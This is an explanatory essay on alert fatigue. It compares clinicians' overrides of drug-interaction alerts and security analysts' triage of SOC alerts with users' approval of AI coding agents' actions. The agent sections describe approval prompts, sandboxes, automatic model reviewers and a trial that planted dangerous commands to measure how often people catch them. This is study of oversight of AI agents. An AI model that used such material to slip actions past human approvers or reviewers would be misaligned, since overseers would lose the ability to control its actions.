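# Alert fatigue in medicine and security operations, and how often AI agents can usefully ask for approval

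## What alerts, overrides and approval requests are

An alert is an automated message telling a person that something may need attention or action. In medicine, alerts are part of clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians during care, for example by warning about a drug interaction while they prescribe. In computer security, alerts go to the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and investigates alerts. People in both fields complain that alerts are too numerous and often irrelevant. They worry about alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Definitions vary, and *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), for instance, treats fatigue as a mental state rather than simply an action.

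AI agents have added a third setting. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Many agents pause before some of these actions to ask a person for permission, which is called an approval request. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call this practice runtime approval and found it in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. They also use the term "approval fatigue", modeled on "alert fatigue". How well the comparison holds depends on how similar the decisions are in the three settings, which is easiest to see by following one decision from each.

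### A drug-interaction alert, from order to override

A patient takes tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate, and a doctor starts to order sildenafil for erectile dysfunction. Together the two drugs can cause a marked fall in blood pressure. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the software that would have handled this order between 2009 and 2011 at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software compared it with the patient's list of active medications, using about 5,000 interaction rules. Its response depended on the severity of the interaction. If the combination was life-threatening (Level 1), the doctor had to discontinue the interacting drug to proceed. This is a hard stop, an alert that blocks the action and that the recipient cannot override. For the mildest interactions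 (Level 3), the software displayed a notice that did not interrupt the doctor.

Sildenafil with tamsulosin belonged to Level 2, which produced an interruptive alert, one that a person must answer or dismiss before work can continue. The alert named the interaction and often suggested what to do about it. The doctor could then cancel the order or override the alert, which means continuing with the order despite it. To override, the doctor had to pick a reason from a short list: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose as recommended, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or "other", with room for an explanation. The order then went through. The first two reasons are promises, and the record of the override does not show whether the doctor kept them.

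Accepting an alert can take more than a click. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency-department system in which a prescriber could resolve an interaction alert only by replacing the drug, but could resolve a dose alert by either replacing the drug or changing the dose. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient measurement or a sensor fault triggers them. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, separate these alarms from decision-support alerts because the signals, the responses and the people who configure them all differ.

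### A security alert, from detection rule to closed ticket

One of the SOC staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table of data, and attackers try to insert such commands into websites, a technique known as SQL injection. The SOC had a detection rule that matched those words in network traffic, so every sale of the furniture set off an alert. The staff could not switch the rule off, even though it was a poor one.

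Such an alert usually passes from the detection tool to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects alerts and logs from many sources, converts them to a common format, links related events and ranks the results. Some centers call the SIEM's output an "alarm" and keep "alert" for the output of single tools, though the wider sense of "alert" covers both. An analyst then investigates, for example by checking whether the activity is still going on and which processes were running on the server. Many centers have a playbook, a document by experienced analysts that sets out the steps for each kind of case. The analyst also needs to know what is normal for the organisation, since new software that nobody announced can look like an intrusion. Finally, the analyst either escalates the case for deeper investigation or closes it.

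Closing requires a label. In Sentinel, the SIEM sold by Microsoft, analysts work on "incidents", which bring together related alerts, and cannot close one without choosing from five classifications:

- true positive (suspicious activity)
- benign positive (suspicious but expected)
- false positive from incorrect alert logic
- false positive from incorrect data
- undetermined

The furniture sale would probably be classed as incorrect logic. In a second example from the same interviews, a rule finds outdated, vulnerable versions of Java and is right every time, but many companies knowingly run old Java. This is instead a benign trigger, an alert that correctly detects what its rule describes when the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Alahmadi and colleagues object to calling both cases false positives, because the term makes a tool that works as designed look broken.

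### An approval request, from proposed command to click

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent may need to run the project's tests. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the approval request a user would see at that point. The request is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and contains the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and the question of whether to proceed.

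The user can answer in four ways. "Yes" runs the command once. A second option also saves a rule that lets commands beginning with `npm test` run without asking in that project, including in later sessions. A third approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, does most of the checking. "No" stops the agent's turn unless the user types a comment, which the agent receives as the reason for the refusal before continuing. The user can also add a comment to a "Yes", but the agent receives it only after the action has run, so it cannot serve as a condition.

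Many actions never produce a request. Claude Code runs read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, with an approval policy that lists when it must ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox or uses the network. How often people see requests depends on such settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several of the company's subscription plans now turn on the automatic reviewer by default.

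### How the three decisions line up

Overriding a drug alert or approving an agent's request lets a waiting action go ahead. Closing a security alert releases nothing, because the activity has already happened or is still happening. If the analyst was wrong to close the alert, a possible attack continues. An unanswered interruptive alert holds up the prescription and an unanswered request holds up the agent, but an unopened security alert delays nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that at the retailer Target in 2013, a tool detected the malware that thieves were using to steal card data and one team passed the warning to another, but nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but the security staff had disabled that function. Even an analyst who spots an attack may be unable to stop it, since staff at an outside provider often have authority only to notify the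 customer.

The three settings also differ in who chose the action. A prescriber has just chosen the drug that the alert warns against, so an override means standing by one's own decision. The user of an agent set the task but did not choose the command. In a SOC, the activity may come from a colleague, a customer or an intruder, and finding out which is a large part of the analyst's work. Drug and security alerts appear because a rule matched a pattern that somebody associated with harm, whereas an agent asks for approval to run `npm test` because of the kind of action it is, with no sign that anything is wrong. A long run of approval requests may therefore contain no danger even when the software is working as intended.

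Reviewing alerts is the analyst's job, although some centers judge analysts by how many tickets they close, and analysts who serve outside customers feel pressure to pass on anything suspicious. By contrast, an alert to a prescriber interrupts the care of a patient, and an approval request pulls a programmer away from other work.

Of the three, the prescriber can probably see the most. The alert itself may contain little information. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Biady, Lee and colleagues, 2024), clinicians interviewed about sample alerts said the alerts lacked the patient's history, the test results and any figure for how likely harm was. But a prescriber can usually find the first two in the record, or ask the patient. Analysts can search logs, but a customer may withhold some of them, and an analyst without the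 right clearance may never see a diagram of the network. The user of an agent sees a command and a short description. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings list under "test", but the request does not display that script, so a user who wants to know what will happen has to open the file.

### The basic measures

Suppose that software screens 100 proposed actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and flags 24 of them for a person to decide.

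| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Safe | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the software flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, 18 of 90, or 20%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts or requests that point to a real problem, 6 of 24, or 25%. The last two are easy to confuse. Three quarters of these alerts are false, but the false positive rate is only 20% because it is a share of the safe cases, not of the alerts. An analyst who complains that nearly all alerts are false positives is describing low precision, which can occur even with a good detector when dangerous cases are rare.

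The remaining measures describe the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer allows all 18 safe flagged actions and 3 of the 6 dangerous ones. If the flags were drug alerts, the override rate (the share of displayed alerts that people override) would be 21 of 24, or 87.5%. If they were requests from an agent, the same figure would be the approval rate (the share of approval requests that people grant). The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer refuses, here 3 of 6, or 50%. It leaves out the 4 dangerous actions that the software missed. Together, the software and the reviewer stop 3 of the 10 dangerous actions, which is the sensitivity multiplied by the catch rate (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

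The override rate depends on what counts as an override. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied alerts in a Seoul emergency department that appeared as text beside the order and required no answer. They counted an override when a physician left the order unchanged, perhaps without having read the alert. Unlike in their earlier work, they also counted one when a physician dropped the order and then entered the identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. This wider definition can only raise the rate. Approval rates also depend on what is counted. Once a user has told the agent not to ask again about a harmless command, those easy approvals are no longer counted, and the rate may fall although the user is no more careful than before.

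### Why a high rate does not show carelessness

If an agent requests approval for 100 actions, 97 of them safe, a perfect reviewer grants the 97 and refuses the other 3, for an approval rate of 97% and a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who clicks "Yes" every time without reading has an approval rate of 100%, only three percentage points higher, and a catch rate of zero. A third reviewer might mistakenly refuse 3 safe actions and grant everything else, including the 3 dangerous ones. That reviewer would have the same 97% approval rate as the perfect one, but a catch rate of zero. An approval rate of 99% would prove that at least 2 dangerous actions were approved, but only if we already knew there were 3.

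The same holds for drug alerts. Xie and colleagues warn against assuming that an override reflects fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, since the alert may have been a duplicate or the case a known exception. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, lists incorrect allergy entries in patients' records among the reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts. An override can be right even when the alert is also right. A prescriber may accept that two drugs interact, judge that the patient needs both, and order blood tests to watch for harm.

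Telling sound judgement from carelessness requires knowing which cases were dangerous. In medicine, reviewers usually establish this from the patients' records. They classify an override as appropriate if they judge, by stated clinical criteria, that it was right. Park and colleagues sorted cases by whether the alert was relevant and whether the physician's response was appropriate, with a further category for responses that nobody could judge. Their override rate is the number of justifiable overrides plus the number of failures to heed a relevant alert, divided by the total number of alerts, so it does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

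With agents, a tester can plant a request that looks dangerous. In a trial that Anthropic describes, the organisers replaced the text of one request partway through each session with that of a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the participant approved it. No dangerous command ran. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. This method directly measures how often people catch dangerous commands, but only those whose danger is plain from the text.

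## How often clinicians override drug alerts, and how often they are right to

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Little has changed since then. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which was still a preprint in March 2026, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%.

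The 95% confidence interval around that average, 73.0% to 86.7%, reflects uncertainty about the average rather than the spread among hospitals. Individual studies reported override rates from 55.4% to 95.7%, so a rate of 60% or 95% at a particular hospital would not be unusual.

It is much less clear how many of these overrides were mistakes. The share that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

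### Override rates by setting and type of alert

Among about 2 million outpatient medication orders in the United States, roughly one in 13 triggered an alert, and prescribers overrode 52.6% of the 157,483 alerts. At a 793-bed American teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The hospital's overrides totaled nearly 340,000 in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on a US government patient safety website.

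Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. Orders for inpatients set off more than three alerts per drug. Four in five alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and ordinary orders set off some of these. For example, a physician prescribing 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate alerts.

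Override rates in smaller studies fall within the same range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) shadowed prescribers on three English cardiology wards and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts.

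Reviews that collect such figures combine studies that counted differently, and sometimes add errors. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which covers 23 studies, gives a range of 46.2% to 96.2%. The 46.2% is its figure for the 793-bed hospital, where the original researchers reported 73.3%. The lower number apparently covers all six types of alert they examined instead of three. The review also lists the primary care study by Slight and colleagues at 53.4% in one table and 60% in another. The study's own figure is 60.2%, and 53.4% is the share of its reviewed overrides that involved the ten most common pairs of drug classes.

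Even within one hospital, the override rate depends heavily on the type of alert. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, prescribers overrode 97.1% of alerts about kidney function but 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. An alert's severity may matter less than one would hope. A thesis by van der Sijs, which reprints the 2006 review, lists a paper in which physicians overrode 85% of low-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium-level ones and 89% of high-level ones.

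Clinicians are much less likely to accept an alert about a drug the patient has had before. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, found the same pattern in a system with an unusually low override rate. Their alerts appeared when a clinician at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, ordered ibuprofen or a similar painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Clinicians accepted 62.6% of the 2,361 alerts. They accepted 96.1% when the patient had no earlier prescription for such a drug, but 25.1% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old.

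This could reflect good judgment or habit, and the override rate alone can't distinguish them. A doctor has a real reason to continue a drug that a patient has taken for a year without trouble. But doctors may also renew prescriptions out of habit, and some harms, such as the stomach bleeding that these painkillers can cause, may appear only after long use.

### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

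To judge overrides in the Boston intensive care units, a group of clinicians first wrote criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and experience, and revised them until everyone agreed. The criteria included whether the patient had reacted badly to the drug before and whether they were receiving it only for comfort at the end of life. Two pharmacists then separately judged 2,448 overrides made between July 2016 and April 2017. They discussed their disagreements and took any that remained to a physician. They judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

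The pharmacists rarely disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, was 0.89 in Boston and between 0.79 and 0.97 in the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collected. Their judgments could still be wrong, because two pharmacists who apply the same list will agree even if the list is too strict or too lenient, and both may miss something that the prescriber knew but never wrote down.

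The reasons prescribers enter for overrides are often unhelpful. In Riyadh, the most common menu choice was "physician approved override", which gives no reason for the approval. For another 37.7% of overrides, physicians chose the option stating that no reason had been selected. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

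A prescriber's reason for overriding an alert can be sensible but untrue. In the Boston primary care practices, Slight and colleagues checked the records for 121 overrides in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. All 121 had passed an initial screening as appropriate, but prescribers had carried out the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). Claims that the patient had already tolerated the drug combination were credible in 63 of 78 cases (80.8%), because enough time had passed since the patient started the newer drug.

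The share of overrides that count as appropriate depends on whether "appropriate" describes the decision at the moment of the click or the care that followed. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of 496 overrides appropriate, or 68.2%. In 214 of those 338, prescribers took the action they had indicated or had a reason that the record supported. Counting only those 214 as appropriate would lower the figure to 43%.

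### Why the results range so widely

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied kidney-related drug alerts in the same 36 primary care practices over the same years, 2009 to 2011. The alerts appeared when a doctor prescribed a drug that was unsuitable, or needed a different dose, for a patient with poor kidney function. The researchers judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate. The table compares both studies with the larger ones.

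| Setting and type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| US outpatients, all medication alerts | 52.6% of 157,483 | 53% of 600 |
| US teaching hospital, inpatients | 73.3% (three types) | about 60% |
| Boston intensive care, five types | 88.5% of 24,231 | 81.6% of 2,448 |
| Riyadh, eleven types (Alsaidan and colleagues) | 95.2% of 4.4 million | 79.5% of 307 |
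| Boston primary care, interactions (Slight and colleagues) | 60.2% of 24,849 | 68.2% of 496 |
| Boston primary care, kidney dosing (Cho and colleagues) | 78.2% of 4,120 | 29.4% of 289 |

Neither primary care sample represents the ordinary prescriber. For interaction alerts, the researchers chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts, then drew eight overrides at random from each. Prescribers who override nearly everything may do so less carefully, in which case 68.2% would understate how often overrides were appropriate across the practices as a whole.

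In the kidney study, Cho and colleagues also left out anyone with 20 or fewer alerts, which removed 93% of the prescribers who had seen a kidney alert. From the rest, they sampled 200 overrides by the 25 heaviest overriders and 100 by the others, of which 194 and 95 were usable. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the heavy overriders' decisions appropriate and 31.6% of the others'. The choice of heavy overriders therefore explains little of the low figure, although the comparison is limited because even the "low-frequency" group overrode 78.9% of its alerts.

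The criteria for judging overrides differed more than the samples did. For interactions, a physician and a pharmacist started with the drugs and classed overrides of certain combinations as inappropriate because of the danger, including sildenafil with tamsulosin, the pair followed in the previous section. For kidney dosing, reviewers went through each patient's record in steps. They checked six months of kidney function, then looked for evidence to support the prescriber's stated reason, and then checked whether the prescriber had tried a substitute or a low starting dose. They often judged an override appropriate when the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly or was close to the threshold. Sometimes they could not find evidence either way. They judged 36% of overrides appropriate for renewals, compared with 5% for new prescriptions.

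The design of the alerts probably accounts for much of the rest. The kidney alerts in these practices used each patient's laboratory results, and the designers had switched off warnings for mild impairment. Clinicians have few good reasons to override an alert that is usually right.

In a study of alerts from 2009 to 2011 in a Boston hospital's intensive care units, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate. The hospital then used software that its own staff had built and tuned. By 2016 it had moved to a commercial system, and the figure was 87.5%. The increase probably came from a larger share of unhelpful alerts rather than from better judgement by the doctors. About half of the newer overrides were of alerts about electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not produced and which the researchers considered clinically insignificant. Many other alerts appeared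 for patients whose kidneys were already recovering.

Small or unusual samples widen the range further. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that between 0% and 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts were appropriate, depending on the study. The 0% comes from only 15 overrides, in a project that looked at cases in which the prescriber had dismissed the alert as inaccurate.

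In Riyadh, the reviewers sampled about 37 alerts of most types, although duplicate-drug alerts made up four fifths of the total. Their figure of 79.5% is therefore an average over types rather than an estimate for the two hospitals. Weighting the same judgements by how often physicians overrode each type gives about 86.5%.

Averages can hide the alerts that matter most. Reviewers in Riyadh found that only 23 of 37 overrides of drug-allergy alerts were appropriate (62%), as were 16 of 37 overrides of alerts for newly recorded allergies (43%). But in a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one American health system, summarised by AHRQ PSNet (2019), reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. So even for allergy alerts alone, there is no general answer to whether doctors are right to override them.

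### Harm after overrides

Few studies have tracked what happened to patients after an override. Only five of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected assessed clinical outcomes. In the 2006 review, van der Sijs found three that did, with adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Most of these events would have been difficult to avoid. In the study with the 6% figure, the researchers judged none of them preventable.

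The most detailed evidence comes from the intensive care study in Boston. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, and reviewers who did not know whether an override had been appropriate searched those cases for injuries. They identified 56 adverse drug events, at a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This sixfold difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. An earlier study in the hospital's intensive care units found a difference in the same direction, though AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) reports that it identified only seven adverse events.

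The sixfold difference is good evidence that the reviewers' categories reflect a real difference, but it has limits. Only four of the 56 events were definite, meaning that nothing except the drug could have caused them. The other 52 might have had another cause, such as the illness that brought the patient to intensive care. Thirty-six of the events were a lengthened QT interval on a heart tracing, which signals a higher risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The researchers counted a corrected QT interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event in itself.

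There is also some circularity, because the criteria for an appropriate override took account of the patient's QT interval before treatment. A patient who started with a long interval was probably more likely both to have an override classed as inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds afterwards, whatever the drug did. For example, the patient who had the one life-threatening event arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds, already above the limit. A prescriber overrode an alert about combining trazodone with ritonavir, an HIV drug the patient took at home, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. The reviewers classed the override as a possible cause.

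If both rates refer to the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug, the totals imply that about 43 of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides and about 13 followed inappropriate ones. Appropriate overrides were less risky but far more numerous, and they can still be followed by harm because a drug that a patient needs can also injure the patient.

These figures don't measure whether patients are better off with the alerts. For that, researchers have to compare clinicians who receive alerts with clinicians who do not. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only seven randomised trials and one cohort study that did so for interaction alerts, with 43,413 participants. The alerts changed prescribing modestly, with an odds ratio of 2.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27).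 For the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent, the odds ratio was 0.86 (0.56 to 1.34). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result for harmful interactions is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or some harm. Deaths were rare in both groups and did not differ significantly.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, is more favourable. It covered 69 studies of alerts at the point of prescribing, not only alerts about drug interactions. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, and patients did better in seven of the ten that reported patient outcomes. But these counts ignore the size of each effect and include studies that were not randomised. Some kinds of prescribing alert may well help patients, but nobody has yet demonstrated this for interaction alerts, which account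 for much of the research on overrides.

If prescribers override about four in five interaction alerts, a weak effect is not very surprising. Any benefit must come mainly from the fifth they don't override, and some of those alerts make no difference to the patient.

### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In July 2013 a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a boy about 39 times the correct dose of Septra, an antibiotic he took regularly and of which he should have had one pill. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in a book and in a series of articles taken from it, *The Overdose* (Wachter, 2015). According to MDedge, a medical news site, the boy was 16, had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy.

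According to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her order so that the dose would be 160 mg, the amount in one pill. She entered 160, but the software was set to treat the number as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It multiplied 160 by the boy's weight (about 38.5 kg, judging by the result), and the order became 6,160 mg, or 38.5 pills.

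The software flagged the dose as excessive at each safeguard the order passed, and each time a person left the dose unchanged, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians. The order also went to a pharmacist for approval. The boy then swallowed the pills one after another. He had a major seizure, but recovered.

These warnings were correct, and the danger was plain to anyone who looked at the number of pills, but the people who dismissed them were also seeing a great many other alerts. At a different hospital, in Riyadh, physicians overrode 97.8% of dose-range alerts, and reviewers agreed with them in 32 of the 36 cases they examined. Clinicians can learn from such experience to dismiss these alerts without reading them, and they will usually be right. The habit becomes dangerous only in a case like the one at UCSF, because the alert looks like all the others.

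The number of alerts may have caused the error, but the case does not prove it. The Hospitalist emphasizes a different explanation, that everyone trusted the electronic record. The two explanations are in tension, since staff who believed the dose on the screen disbelieved a warning from the same system. Both may still be true, because people can come to trust the orders in a system while ignoring its pop-ups. The hospital had also chosen not to set maximum limits that would have made such a dose impossible to order, so the staff's response to the alerts was the only remaining safeguard.

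The case shows that several trained people in a row can pass over a correct and serious warning, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Wachter wrote about this order because it ended in a seizure. Nobody wrote about the orders where someone read the alert and corrected the dose, or about wrong doses that did no visible harm.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate is a fair measure of how often alerts interrupt clinicians without changing what they order. At a 95% override rate, clinicians handle 20 alerts for every one that leads them to drop or change an order. A rate that high is a good reason to examine the alerts, but ranking two hospitals by override rate can easily put the wrong one first.

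The number of wrong overrides per 100 alerts is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate. From the figures above, that is about 25 for the American outpatients (52.6 × 0.47) and about 16 for the intensive care units in Boston (88.5 × 0.184). The intensive care doctors overrode a much larger share of their alerts but seem to have made fewer wrong overrides per alert. This is only a rough comparison, because the criteria differed and the intensive care reviewers chose particular kinds of alert to study.

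The share of appropriate overrides can also mislead on its own. For the intensive care alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, reviewers judged only 3 of 21 overrides appropriate, the lowest share for any alert type. But prescribers had overridden just 2.3% of these alerts. By the same calculation, they made about 2 wrong overrides per 100 alerts, which was also the lowest rate for any type. Prescribers had followed nearly all the good warnings, so the few overrides left to review were mostly errors.

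Both measures also leave out the alerts that clinicians accepted. Van der Sijs points out that cancelling or changing an order because of an alert can itself be a medication error if the patient needed the drug. In the study of gene-based painkiller alerts by Massmann and colleagues, the most common response was to remove the painkiller and order nothing in its place. Those cases count as accepted alerts whether the doctor realised that the patient could do without the drug or the patient went home in pain.

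## How security analysts handle floods of alerts

Security analysts receive far more alerts than they can read, and very few come from successful attacks. At an American supercomputing center whose logs researchers have studied in detail, about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. The number of attacks that analysts miss because of the volume is much harder to determine. Hospital reviewers can check a patient's record to judge whether a clinician was right to override an alert, but if a security operations center closes an alert about a real intrusion and never finds the intruder, its records will list the alert as harmless.

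### What it takes to check one alert

Many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers, usually three. As Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) describe in *SAIBERSOC*, Tier 1 analysts triage the incoming alerts, which means picking out possible threats and ranking them. They escalate these to Tier 2, where analysts trained in forensics work out who is attacking and how to contain the damage. Tier 3 analysts develop tailored responses when an attack threatens critical operations. Tier 1 analysts are typically the most junior, but as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a closed alert may receive no further review, whereas a second analyst will look at an escalated one.

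Checking an alert means finding out what caused it. In one case from a European SOC, 15 alerts reported port scanning, which is probing machines for open network services and is often an early step in an attack. The alerts covered 2,034 events logged over four hours, all from a server that the organisation itself used to search for vulnerabilities. Its equipment database listed the server's role, so an analyst who looked there could close the case easily, but without that information the alerts would have needed a proper investigation.

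In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave this case and five others to 12 full-time analysts at the same SOC and asked whether each was a true or false alarm, and why. The analysts' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Even the 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because at least four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have been right about two thirds of the time.

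The gap between decisions and explanations suggests that analysts often recognise a harmless alert by its general appearance. This is quick and usually works, but gives little protection against an attack that looks like routine activity. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the alerts correctly, although 12 people are too few to rule out a connection.

### Whether false positives are a major problem

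Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners before doing the interviews that the furniture example comes from. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve said most intrusion detection systems (software that watches for signs of attack) produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. Eighteen said people had to be involved in detecting possible attacks and in the initial analysis.

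The researchers then interviewed 21 staff at seven SOCs. The "99%" in their paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated in conversation that 99% of the alarms were false positives and said that the team "still have to look at them". The survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One said that one in every 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

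But three years earlier, when Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. (The paper's introduction says that nobody considered them one, but its results table suggests that three people did.) The most common complaint was that SOC staff did not know what was connected to the network they were defending. Five of the seven analysts who discussed this saw it as a problem, as did 60% of managers.

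The two studies can both be right, partly because practitioners use "false positive" in different ways. Several of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed applied the term only to a tool's mistakes, not to benign triggers. One incident responder said benign triggers made up most of the volume. Someone who uses the term this way can truthfully report few false positives and still spend most of the day closing harmless alerts.

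The studies also covered different questions. A problem can be frequent without being serious if staff know how to deal with it. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed tuned their systems by hand as false positives came up, and one manager said his team was "pretty good at figuring false positives out". Five of the 18 interviewees complained about floods of unfiltered and unrelated data, but the researchers classified this under "threat intelligence", the information about current threats that SOCs buy or collect.

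Differences between the samples probably matter less. Thirteen of the 18 people in the earlier study worked in-house, where it is easier to change a bad rule, compared with 11 of the 21 in the later one. Two of the ten managers named false positives as a problem, compared with one of the eight analysts, so managers do not seem to be less bothered by alerts just because they do not have to read them.

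Another manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he could tune out every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing better detection rules, describes two problems that a single SOC can easily have at once. It cites the earlier of the two studies as evidence that SOCs lack rules for new threats, and the later one as evidence that their existing rules are not specific enough.

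### What one center's logs contain

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained more than 115 million alerts that one network monitoring tool produced between 2018 and 2022. The alerts came from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, where a SOC of nine people protects thousands of servers. With help from two NCSA analysts, the researchers sorted the alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

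| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Benign triggers were the largest group, as the incident responder had said of his own work, but the category is broad. About 2.6 million of these alerts mostly reported that the monitoring tool had failed to record something, which isn't suspicious activity. Another 2.7 million came from outside companies that helped the center test its defences, and most of those concerned a single software flaw in early 2022. The mix could be very different at another center or in another year.

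The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from only three attacks, so they are also less informative than they look. In one, an intruder took over a server through a misconfigured database and used it to scan and guess passwords elsewhere, which set off 1,101 alerts. The other two set off 12 alerts and one alert.

An automatic system handled 44.9% of the alerts in this period, for example by blocking the address they came from. That left about 13,800 a day. If analysts spent one minute on each, they would need 229 hours a day, far more than nine people can work, so they must deal with most alerts in bulk or leave them unopened. The number of alerts per day is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions analysts make.

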